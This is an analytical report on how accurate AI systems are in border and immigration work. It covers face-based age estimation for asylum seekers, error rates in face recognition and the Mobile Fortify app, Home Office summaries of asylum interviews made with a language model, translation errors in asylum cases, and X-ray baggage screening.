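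Better photographs would therefore help a great deal but wouldn't be enough. The results also varied by region. Across the four sets, the software judged more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa to be adults, compared with less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. Europeans made up less than 2% of the asylum seekers whose ages British officials assessed in 2025. The differences between boys and girls were less consistent, with the software misjudging boys more often in the border photographs and girls more often in the office ones.

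Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. It said such bias affects every algorithm in NIST's evaluation, that the causes are complex and often related to image quality, and that its own algorithm's bias is low compared with that of others of similar accuracy. NIST's data partly support the first claim. The leading algorithms tend to overestimate the ages of East Africans, so the Home Office couldn't easily solve the problem by choosing another supplier. If poor photographs cause much of the bias, the department has particular reason to worry, because its photographs of new arrivals are often poor.

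The 16-year-olds in NIST's test differ from those British officers would check, so the software's error rate could be higher or lower in practice. Officers wouldn't use it on anyone they accept is a child, so the 16-year-olds they did check would tend to look older than most. Many would also have been hungry, ill or frightened for months, and the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, warns that existing systems are unlikely to have been tested on such young people. The disputed group also includes 17-year-olds, who should be harder for any system to tell from adults. On the other hand, the two-thirds figure is for a challenge age of 18 with no human judgement, and the Home Office intends to keep the decision with its officers. We therefore can't use the software's error rate in this one test to predict how many children officers would wrongly treat as adults.

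### What a higher challenge age changes

A higher challenge age reduces the number of children the software judges to be adults, but Lighthouse Reports found that it also widens the relative gap in error rates between regions. Cognitec's software was more than twice as likely to judge a 16-year-old to be an adult if the child was from West Africa rather than Eastern Europe when the challenge age was 18, and more than ten times as likely when it was 24.

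An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose the software's age estimates for 16-year-olds average 18.5 years in group A and 16 in group B, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years in each group. The table shows the share of 16-year-olds in each group that the software would classify as adults.

| Challenge age | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
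| 18 | 57.9% | 21.2% | 36.7 points | 2.7 |
| 21 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 13.6 points | 7.0 |
| 24 | 1.4% | 0.07% | 1.3 points | 20 |

As the challenge age rises, only unusually large errors push an estimate above it. Group A's estimates start 2.5 years closer to the challenge age than group B's, so estimates above it become much rarer in group B than in group A.

Children in group A gain the most from a higher challenge age, even though the ratio makes it look less fair. Out of 1,000 of them, the software would misjudge 579 with a challenge age of 18 and 14 with a challenge age of 24. If the Home Office cares about how many African children it houses with adults, the growing ratio is a poor reason to keep the challenge age low. But the ratio shows that a higher challenge age leaves the underlying bias in place, and that most of the remaining errors would affect group A.

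A margin of error means that more adults enter the child system. According to the Home Office's guide, the software could allow a margin similar to the one officers use, but the department hasn't announced a challenge age.

### The officers' own mistakes

Under the current rule, officers treat someone who claims to be a child, but has no documents to prove it, as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and behaviour "very strongly suggest" an age "significantly over 18". If they doubt the claim but this standard isn't met, they treat the person as a child and refer the case to a local authority. The UK Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2021. The rule works much like a challenge age, although it sets no exact age. The borders inspector has found officers' decisions inconsistent.

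In the year to March 2026, 6,420 people went through this first assessment, and officers judged 43% of them to be adults. Officers judged 1,885 people to be adults in the second half of 2025, and later assessments have found 326 of them (17%) to be children. For the whole of 2025, the number found to be children was 755, according to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*.

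The 17% is probably too low, because it counts as adults everyone whose case was still pending or whose age nobody reassessed. The borders inspector examined a sample of 100 decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people in the sample whom officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 of them (76%) were children. That share is probably too high for officers' decisions in general, because actual adults have less reason to ask for a second assessment.

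The officers' 17% and the software's two thirds can't be compared directly, because they are shares of different groups. Of the people whom officers judged to be adults, 17% were really children, whereas the software judged two thirds of children to be adults.

The officers' false positive rate can be roughly estimated. If they judged 43% of people to be adults in the second half of 2025 as well, they treated about 2,500 others as children. If all of those were children, officers misjudged 326 of about 2,826 children, or 12%. If only half were, the rate would be 326 of about 1,576, or 21%. Both figures leave out children who were misjudged as adults but have not yet been identified.

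Even this isn't a fair comparison with Cognitec's result, because officers are supposed to allow a wide margin above 18, while the two-thirds figure allows none. With a challenge age of 24, the software might misjudge fewer children than the officers do, but it would also treat many more adults as children. A fair test would give the software and the officers the same disputed cases and count both kinds of error.

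Dorling, the Helen Bamber Foundation's policy director, says existing evidence shows that AI is even less accurate and more biased than people when judging age, with similar patterns of errors. But that evidence doesn't compare the software with border officers judging people who have just arrived, so it doesn't establish which would do better at the border.

### How officers might use an estimate

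The Home Office says the software is an "assistive tool" that doesn't replace or overrule human judgement, and that officers will always treat people as children when unsure of their age. So the most important comparison is between officers' decisions with the software and without it. The result will depend on what officers do when they disagree with the software.

Suppose officers assess 1,000 children whose ages are disputed. Working alone, they would judge 150 of them to be adults. The software would classify 500 as adults, including 120 of those 150, because it will often overestimate the age of a teenager who looks old to an officer. If the Home Office treated people as adults only when the officers and the software agreed that they were, the number of misjudged children would fall from 150 to 120. If either an officer's judgment or the software's result were enough for officers to treat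 someone as an adult, the number would rise to 530.

The first policy protects more children despite the software's inaccuracy, but it would also let more adults into the child system. The second catches more adults who lie about their age, but harms the additional 380 children. The Home Office's promise to treat uncertain cases as children seems to rule out a formal version of the second policy. In practice, though, an estimate of 21 could convince an officer who had been in doubt, especially since people tend to trust a computer's answer.

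The department told Parliament in July 2026 that it had not yet decided how to display the results or how much weight officers should give them. An officer is likely to trust a result shown as "21" more than one shown as "between 17 and 25", even if both come from the same calculation.

Human Rights Watch, Foxglove and 61 other groups want the Home Office to abandon the plan. Human Rights Watch says that no other government appears to use the technology in this way and fears that others will copy Britain. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium doesn't rule out using the technology, but insists that an estimate should never be the sole or deciding reason for treating a young person as an adult. It also wants independent validation and transparent testing first.

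## How reliable is face recognition at and beyond the border gate?

The best face recognition algorithms rarely make mistakes when they compare a cooperative traveller with their passport photo. They are more likely to match the wrong person when they search a large database, and false matches are far more common for some groups than for others. US immigration agents now run such searches on the street with an app called Mobile Fortify. As of March 2026, the government had not published the app's error rate.

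### Comparing two faces

Face recognition software finds the face in a photograph, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The developer trains the network so that two pictures of the same person give similar embeddings. The software then compares two embeddings and returns a *similarity score*. The system's owner sets a threshold, and if the score reaches it, the software treats the two faces as the same person's.

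Each developer has its own scale for these scores, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that the scores are not probabilities. A *false match* occurs when pictures of two different people score above the threshold, and a *missed match* occurs when two pictures of the same person score below it.

A *one-to-one* check compares two photographs, as when someone unlocks their phone with their face or a border gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. A *one-to-many* search compares one face with every face in a database, such as a list of wanted people.

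A passport gate stops an innocent traveller when it fails to match their face to their own passport photo, whereas a search for wanted persons stops one when it wrongly matches their face to someone on the wanted list.

### How false matches grow with the database

Apple claims that a random person has about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone with Face ID. Suppose a border system has the same false match rate, f, for each comparison. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a person who isn't in a database of N people will match at least one of them is

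1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>,

which is close to fN when fN is small.

| People in the database | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a phone) | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 300 (one flight) | 0.03% | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 12 million | 99.999% | 12 |

A threshold that is very safe for a phone would therefore be useless for searching 12 million people. Large databases need a much stricter one, which good algorithms can meet. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* says that in a NIST test reported in February 2023, Idemia's algorithm found 99.88% of the people it searched for among 12 million police mugshots. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page from Idemia's competitor Neurotechnology, gives the best result as missing 0.12% of people when 0.3% of searches for people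 outside the database return a false match. Since each search compares a face with 12 million others, that is about one false match in four billion comparisons.

Even these error rates would be too high for some uses. Suppose again that 10 million travellers cross a border and the police want 100 of them. With a database of 12 million people, the system would find nearly all 100 but also flag about 30,000 others, so only one flag in 300 would be right. With a database of only 10,000, the formula gives about 25 false flags, so 80% of all flags would be right. Border photographs are often worse than mugshots, so real results would probably be worse too, but the comparison is a strong argument for short watchlists.

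NIST explains that some algorithms don't follow the formula, and their false match rate may stay flat as the database grows, because they adjust each score to the rest of the database or use an index instead of comparing every pair. An agency therefore can't rely on a one-to-one result to predict how an algorithm will perform in searches.

Police investigators often use no similarity threshold, as in the Oregon system that Amazon helped develop. The software then returns faces even when the person isn't in the database, and all of those matches are wrong.

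### Whose photographs trained the software?

Face recognition should transfer from consumer products to borders more easily than a chatbot transfers to fraud detection, because the task stays the same, though the photographs may differ. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, Grother (2026) illustrates the method with DeepFace, a 2014 network that Facebook trained on pictures its users had uploaded. A supplier of border systems could train on web photographs, official ones or both.

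NIST's tests don't show how a face recognition algorithm was trained, because NIST treats each algorithm as a black box to protect the developer's trade secrets. It also keeps its test photographs private so developers can't train on them. HID, which sells face recognition for airports, claims to have trained its algorithm on AI-generated images, according to Biometric Update's *HID makes the case for airport biometrics built for real-world conditions*. Without such information, outsiders can't tell whether a border system was trained on consumer tasks or built for border screening.

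The border and commercial markets for face recognition also overlap. Cognitec, the Home Office's supplier for age estimation, helps airports verify passengers. Casinos, stadiums and shops run one-to-many searches much like those of a border agency. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission reported that a system once used for such searches by the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced thousands of false matches, and banned the chain from using such technology for five years.

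### What NIST has measured

NIST's newest one-to-many results date from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of the tests, including searching 12 million mugshots and matching visa photographs with border photographs. It reported over 40% fewer errors in the visa and border test than with its 2025 algorithm. But a border agency can't work out from a relative improvement how many people the algorithm still misses.

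Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports March 2026 results for an Iris ID algorithm in one-to-one checks. At a threshold that allows one false match in a million, the algorithm missed 1.08% of matches between border photographs. It ranked 112th of more than 350, so the leaders do better. At a large airport checking 50,000 travellers a day, it would wrongly refuse about 540 at the first attempt. Even if five people a day used someone else's passport, over 99% of refusals would be mistakes.

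The software's age matters a great deal, and an agency that keeps an algorithm for a decade misses the improvements made since. Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 gave similarity scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Ten algorithms also found Grother's 2004 portrait among 12 million others when he searched with a picture of himself in full profile.

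Poor photographs still cause errors. Missed and false matches are both more common when a person's head is turned to the side. Very small images, such as a face 32 pixels wide, can score as close matches to photographs of strangers. Children are harder to recognise because their faces change quickly. In a search of 1.6 million border photographs, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose stored picture had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

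Better cameras don't remove the differences between groups. NIST tested an algorithm from the company Innovatrics on good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The threshold was meant to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall.

| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 21 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
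| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

Differences can be even larger in one-to-many searches. NIST used a database of about 350,000 people and set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database returned a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was roughly 40%, about 200 times as high. Part of the gap arose because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but accounting for that still leaves a difference of about 60 times. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so an agency can avoid much of the problem by choosing its algorithm carefully.

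The make-up of the database matters as well. For a person from group i, the average number of false matches is

n<sub>1</sub>f<sub>i1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub>f<sub>i2</sub> + …,

where n<sub>j</sub> is the number of people from group j in the database and f<sub>ij</sub> is the false match rate between the two groups. In NIST's invented example, the database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in 10 million, and a woman never matches a man. Each woman then gets 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2 false matches on average and each man 0.008. If the system searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, women get 200 of the 208 false matches, although they make up only a fifth of the database.

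According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches can be more common for a group that was underrepresented in the training photographs. Missed matches depend more on the camera. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at the wrong height can distort the face of someone very tall or short.

NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches. This protects that group, but the system then misses more true matches for everyone.

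### Errors at airport gates

NIST's error rates don't include everything that can go wrong at a real gate. Biometric Update describes a traveller in Indonesia whom the gates refused five times because his T-shirt had David Bowie's face on it. HID's Matthew Insley argued that the gates had worked correctly, since they must not let two faces through as one. But no staff were there to help.

HID also presented results from several unnamed US airports. It said its system verified passengers five times faster than staff had done by hand and had drawn no complaints. Neither figure measures how often the gates refuse an honest passenger, and someone who gets through on the third attempt may not complain.

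Face recognition is known to be weak at telling twins apart. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested algorithms on photographs of twins. They set the threshold so that one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex would falsely match. Five of the most accurate algorithms falsely matched at least 99.5% of identical twins and 78% to 85% of fraternal twins of the same sex. A threshold high enough to separate twins would also reject far too many genuine matches. Algorithms that were better at recognising other people were no better with twins. The team suggested using skin texture, which requires sharper images than many algorithms process.

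About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, so a busy airport will see many of them. Digi Yatra, India's face recognition system for air passengers, refused entry at Mumbai airport's gates to identical twin brothers who had registered separately. Rai (2026) reports in *Twins mistaken for one by Digi Yatra, stopped at Mumbai airport gates* that they had to join the ordinary queue.

The EU's Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps with digital records that include travellers' faces and fingerprints. In May 2026, border officers at Cluj-Napoca in Romania told a British woman that she might have overstayed in the Schengen area. The system had no record of her leaving after a trip to Amsterdam, but her twin sister had made that trip. The officers let the woman go after about 15 minutes, according to Adevărul's *Sistemul de scanare facială a dat greș în România*, which relays a report by Politico,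 where she works.

Nobody has established the cause. Niovi Vavoula, a professor at the University of Luxembourg who has advised EU legislators on the system, suspects that Dutch border control recorded the sister's trip wrongly, two days after the system became fully active, and that the Romanian officers then relied on the face alone. The sisters had different first names, passports and fingerprints, so a full check should have told them apart. The European Commission said that member states are responsible for the data and that travellers can ask for corrections.

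These are single incidents, so they don't show how often gates fail. The twin study measures an error rate, but only for the algorithms, not for a whole border check with passports and fingerprints.

Some travellers also try to deceive the gate. In countries that let passport applicants supply their own photograph, two people can submit a *morph*, a picture that blends their faces, and both may then be able to use the same passport. Software trained to detect morphs often fails on blending methods it hasn't seen. Grother notes that detection works more generally when the software can also compare the passport picture with a live photograph, as a border gate can.

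### From the port of entry to the street

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) announced face recognition at ports of entry in 2018, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports that CBP adapted this technology under President Biden into a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which at first only agents near the southern border used. But the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CBP, says it developed the app under President Trump. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents across the country now use the app to photograph a person's face and search government databases, which can return the person's name and immigration status.

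The search behind Mobile Fortify, the DHS face-scanning app, is much harder than the one at an airport boarding gate. A gate can compare a passenger who is facing the camera with the few hundred people booked on the flight. Mobile Fortify draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a search covered them all with a false match rate of one in a million, it would return about 1,200 false matches on average. To keep false matches to one search in 100 for people who aren't in the databases, the rate would have to be about one in 120 billion. These figures assume that false matches rise in proportion to the number of images searched. A narrower search, or an algorithm whose false matches rise more slowly, could do much better.

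Mobile Fortify may work well with good photographs. Mother Jones (2026) reports that its technology comes from the Japanese company NEC, whose algorithm led one of NIST's categories in 2023. But NIST tested a prototype on police mugshots, not the app on pictures taken by agents on the street. Agents received the app while it was still in beta, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*. The app doesn't verify anyone's identity, according to beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, which quotes reporting by WIRED, so a match is a lead that someone still has to check.

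In January 2026, agents scanned the face of Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, an Uber driver and US citizen, as he waited for a fare at Minneapolis airport. He told Mother Jones that the app identified him as someone called Ali. The agents tried again, failed to identify him and left. DHS declined to answer questions about the incident. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) also reports that the app has made mistakes. Cox's news site, 404 Media, had earlier described a woman whom the app misidentified twice.

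Such reports show that the app can be wrong but not how often. Agents had used it more than 100,000 times by January 2026. If one scan in 100 returned the wrong person, that would mean at least 1,000 misidentifications; at one in 10,000, it would mean at least ten. The few known cases are compatible with either rate, because the people scanned may never learn whose name the app displayed.

DHS calls the app a lawful tool that supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification". Officials told the Wall Street Journal that it speeds up arrests and leads agents to detain fewer people who are in the country legally. This is plausible because a correct match can clear someone at once. DHS could support the claim by publishing how many scans returned a match, how many matches were wrong and how many people agents detained as a result.

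DHS has also weakened its public safeguards. A 2023 directive set requirements for its use of face recognition, including bias testing, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. In October 2025 DHS removed a policy on oversight and privacy for such tools from its website, and it had not published a replacement by March 2026.

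Several lawsuits challenge the app or the stops in which agents use it. Illinois and Chicago have sued DHS, and they state in court filings that DHS keeps all the app's biometric data for 15 years, including data on US citizens. In Hussen v. Noem, a class action brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the plaintiffs allege that agents stop people and scan their faces because of their perceived race or ethnicity. Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters* describes a case in Maine over scans of people who observe ICE operations. No court appears to have ruled on the app itself. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats in Congress announced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would stop immigration agents from using face recognition.

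ICE plans to give a second app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. The app would search hundreds of millions of images to check a person's immigration status. Nate Wessler of the ACLU objects that local officers have no training in immigration decisions, so they may be less able than ICE agents to recognise when a match is wrong.

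## Can general text and image models handle asylum files, visa checks and baggage scans?

General language models can turn a long asylum interview into a readable summary, but specialists at the Home Office rejected 9% of the summaries in a pilot and 22% of a sample from live use. Translation software has made errors that contributed to refusals of asylum, though the known cases don't show how often this happens. Baggage scans look so different from photographs that a model's skill with photographs is weak evidence of its skill with scans.

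### Summaries of asylum interviews

The transcript of a British asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense it for the official who decides the claim. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, uses the department's policy notes to answer questions about the applicant's country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. The Home Office has not published the instructions it gives the model.

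The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the summaries in two offices. The pilot ran in two eight-week phases in 2024, with 60 officials using the tool in the first and 45 in the second. In each phase, 15 others worked without it. The officials with the tool logged 334 cases, and those without it logged 95.

Technical specialists checked every summary before the officials could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or lacking information. The pilot's other results therefore describe only the summaries that passed.

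Officials with a summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The officials reported their own times, and the figure leaves out the specialists' checking time. Some officials said they saved little because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

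The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups. A similar share of each group's decisions met its standard, and it concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions. But the pilot was too small to be strong evidence for this. Even if reviewers had assessed all 429 logged cases, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The tool could have lowered the share of satisfactory decisions from 51% to 42% without the pilot reliably detecting it.

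The baseline was also poor, so a finding that the tool left quality unchanged is not very reassuring. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by Britain's borders inspector, reports that only 51% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025, which includes both phases of the pilot. Senior caseworkers review the work of the specialists who assess these decisions, and in the same year they rated only 28% of the specialists' checks satisfactory.

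### Omissions and inventions

A summary can add a fact that isn't in the transcript or leave out one that matters. Suppose a woman says that police detained her in March, that she complained, and that they detained her again in June because of the complaint. The summary might include a court conviction she never mentioned. It might also include only the March detention, which is accurate, but then the official may never learn that the police retaliated.

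An official who suspects that a statement in the summary is invented can search the transcript for a passage that supports it, though this is slow without references. An omission leaves no statement to look up, so the official has to read the whole transcript to find it. Someone who reads only the summary can't detect either error, because a flawed summary can be as fluent and consistent as a correct one.

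These errors correspond to precision and recall. Suppose a transcript contains ten facts that matter to the claim, and a summary reports seven of them correctly and makes one false statement. Then 88% of its statements are right (precision), but it has kept only 70% of the facts (recall). A check that looks only for false statements would miss the three omissions.

An omission can also affect the next step. An official who doesn't know about the woman's complaint has no reason to ask the policy tool how her country treats people who complain about the police.

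Norris, then the border security minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that officials must read all the evidence before deciding. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* that officials don't have to check the tool's output against the original. Both can be true, since an official can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

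A summary can save time even when an official still reads the full asylum interview transcript, because people can read a story faster if they already know its outline. Officials in the Home Office pilot described the summary as a refresher. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that the tool can save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But the pilot didn't separate faster reading from skipped pages, and the time saving of a third could include both.

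### What happened after the pilot

When an MP asked about the summaries' error rates, Norris gave only the figures from the pilot. A week later, in April 2026, the Home Office introduced the summaries for all its asylum caseworkers. Specialists then checked a sample of summaries from live use.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Failed the first review | 9% | 22% |
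| Failed a second review | No second review reported | 30 of the 56 reviewed again |
| Reasons for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for factual consistency |

The 30 summaries that failed the second review were 15% of the sample. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' view that the failure rates at both reviews are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. If the sample was random, the true failure rate at the first review was probably between 17% and 28%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference from the pilot. But the standards also changed, so we can't tell whether the summaries got worse.

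According to Illingworth, who cites the Home Office's reply to a freedom of information request, reviewers using the new standard also score whether a summary includes the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot make it fail. A summary that omits the June arrest could therefore pass if the reviewer still found it useful and consistent. The published counts of 139 passes and 45 failures also leave 19 of the 203 summaries unexplained.

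Officials can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Given the failure rate in the sample, the number is probably low because officials rarely notice or report errors. The applicant would be best placed to spot an omission but doesn't see the summary.

Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the estimate assumes one for each of roughly 70,000 cases. If the 203 summaries checked were chosen at random, they are enough to give a rough overall error rate, whatever the total. They are too few to compare error rates between nationalities or languages, and checking them doesn't correct errors in the rest.

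The group also found that the average number of monthly decisions had fallen by about 42% compared with the same period in 2025, while the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. The 23 minutes saved in the pilot therefore haven't led to faster decisions overall. These figures don't show that the tool slowed anyone down, because there are other possible causes. Tuckett found severe staffing problems, for example, and 42% of decision-makers left in the year or so to May 2025.

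### The policy search and unofficial chatbots

In a separate pilot, 50 officials used the policy search tool and 30 worked without it. The tool saved 37 minutes per case, and the officials said it gave enough information for 82% of their queries. This pilot had the same two weaknesses, since the officials reported their own results and the Home Office checked only a sample of decisions.

The borders inspector later found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". Of the 138 decision-makers who gave an opinion in his July 2025 survey, about 52% agreed that the information from the AI tools they had used was accurate and relevant, 15% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Users' opinions are limited evidence, because a wrong answer about an unfamiliar country can look plausible. According to EIN, specialists had stopped testing the tool by August 2026.

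Inspectors also found that officials had used Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In the survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers had used AI tools other than the two official ones, though some of this use may have been permitted. The pilots did not measure the accuracy of chatbots that officials use privately.

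The inspector may look at the official tools more closely. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says his office has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. The Home Office replied that the tools don't make decisions and that it had already committed to publishing updated evaluations.

An appeal may not provide a fully separate check. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that the tribunals have trained immigration judges to use a restricted version of Copilot for outlines, summaries and lists of disputed issues. The judges must do the analysis themselves, but they can use Copilot to check their decisions for omissions. If Copilot compares a decision with a summary that lacks a fact, it can't detect that the decision lacks it too.

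### How a translation error becomes a contradiction

A changed pronoun, as in the Afghan refugee's case, can make an honest applicant seem to lie. In an invented example, an applicant writes in Pashto, "I hid in my uncle's house until morning." Software translates this as "We hid in my uncle's house until morning." At her interview, a human interpreter correctly translates her answer that she was alone. The judge sees two contradictory English statements with no sign of a translation error, and may conclude that she is lying.

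A low error rate per sentence isn't enough to prevent this. If a statement has 200 sentences and each has an independent 1% chance of an error that changes its meaning, the chance of at least one such error is

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> = 87%.

Even if one sentence in 1,000 contained an error, the chance would be 18%. Most of these errors wouldn't create a contradiction, but a statement contains many names, dates and family relationships that the authorities can compare with an interview.

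Translation errors also make real contradictions less informative. Suppose that with perfect translation 10% of honest applicants and 50% of dishonest ones would contradict themselves. A contradiction would then be five times as common among dishonest applicants. Now suppose that translation errors create a false contradiction in 30% of all cases. The shares rise to

1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37% and 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%.

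Contradictions are now less than twice as common among dishonest applicants as among honest ones, so a judge who gives them the same weight as before will refuse many honest people.

### Known cases and missing error rates

US immigration agencies use several translation systems. *Faulty Translations Jeopardize Asylum Applications*, citing The Guardian, reports that Customs and Border Protection has its own app, CBP Translate, but that Google Cloud provides the translations. An agency's own app can therefore depend on a general model, and the app's name doesn't show that anyone has adapted the model to asylum cases.

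Translation systems have less to learn from in languages with little text online. In PBS's *Lost in Translation*, the journalist Andrew Deck says that the usual problems with idioms and dialects are worse in Pashto and Dari. A translator told him that the tools he had tested struggled with military ranks. Many Afghans seek asylum on the grounds that they worked with US or allied forces, so an error in a rank could make a true account look false.

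Errors also occur in widely spoken languages. Futurism describes a Spanish-speaking woman whose application failed after a translation tool misinterpreted one of her words as "boss". Sometimes the tool doesn't work at all. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) reports that lawyers missed a crucial detail of a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. Since her own side was using the app, banning officials from using machine translation wouldn't have helped her.

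The only figure in these accounts is one translator's estimate, quoted by The Star, that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. He worked with Respond Crisis Translation, which helps asylum seekers and may see more difficult cases than is typical. He was also estimating from memory, and a "problem" didn't necessarily change the outcome, so we can't use his figure as an error rate for Pashto or Dari.

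These reports date from 2023 or describe tools from that time, and newer models may translate much better. To test this, professional translators would have to compare original statements with the software's versions and count the errors that change the meaning. They would have to count separately for each language, because a low error rate in Spanish could bring down the overall average even if the rate in Dari were high.

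### Screening posts for visas

Software that screens the social media posts of visa applicants or visa holders would have to find the right person's accounts, translate the posts and decide which ones suggest a threat. It could fail at any of these steps, for example by confusing two people with the same name, mistranslating a joke, or flagging a post that quotes a threat in order to condemn it.

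Errors also accumulate over many posts, as they do over many faces in a database. If the program wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000 and the errors are independent, someone with 1,000 harmless posts has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. To reduce that chance to 1%, the program could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 100,000. But the errors would be correlated, because the program may repeatedly misclassify posts by a person who often writes sarcastically or in dialect. Fewer people would then be falsely flagged, but each would have several flags and look especially suspicious.

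The error rate per post could therefore be very misleading. A visa office would need to know the program's recall and how many harmless applicants it flags for at least one post.

Under the US manual on Google Translate that ProPublica published, officers judged posts themselves, so the manual isn't evidence of how accurately a program could judge them. Tests on scam messages don't show this either, because scam messages usually contain a request, while a visa officer may be trying to infer someone's intentions from a joke or a political opinion.

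### Why a baggage scan is unlike a photograph

General image models learn mostly from photographs, which record the light that surfaces reflect. An opaque object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it. A baggage scanner sends X-rays through the bag and measures how much comes out the other side, so every object along the beam's path affects the same point in the image.

For a beam with a single energy, the intensity that gets through is

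I = I<sub>0</sub> e<sup>−(μ<sub>1</sub>t<sub>1</sub> + μ<sub>2</sub>t<sub>2</sub> + …)</sup>,

where I<sub>0</sub> is the original intensity, t is the thickness of each object and μ measures how strongly its material absorbs X-rays. In practice, this means that we can multiply the fractions that the objects let through. Suppose a knife lets through half of the beam, a layer of clothes 90% and a laptop 20%.

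| Behind the knife | Beam that gets through beside the knife | Beam that gets through the knife |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 90% | 45% |
| Laptop | 20% | 10% |

The same knife is more than four times darker over the laptop than over the clothes, but it stands out less because it lowers the intensity by 10 percentage points instead of 45. A model trained on photographs, where objects usually have solid surfaces and clear edges, may detect the knife and the laptop as one object.

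Colours can also mislead a general image model. Many scanners measure absorption at two energies and use the difference to estimate the type of material. They typically show organic materials in orange and metals in blue, regardless of how the objects would look in a photograph. An orange block in a scan could be cheese or plastic explosive.

Some scanners take a second image from another angle, which may separate objects that overlap in the first. But the software has to work out which shapes in the two images belong to the same object. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025) is one attempt to combine the two views.

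### Vision-language models at the scanner

Conventional detectors learn a fixed list of prohibited items from labelled scans. A *vision-language model* processes images and text together, so an operator could describe a new item, such as a new kind of weapon, in words instead of collecting thousands of scans of it. Researchers have developed such models specifically for baggage, including *STING-BEE* (2025) and *OneFocus* (2026), but good results from either wouldn't show that a general chatbot can screen bags.

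A fair comparison of these systems is harder than it sounds. Conventional detectors draw a box around each item, and tests usually count the item as found only if the box overlaps enough with the correct one. The usual measure is

overlap = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by either box.

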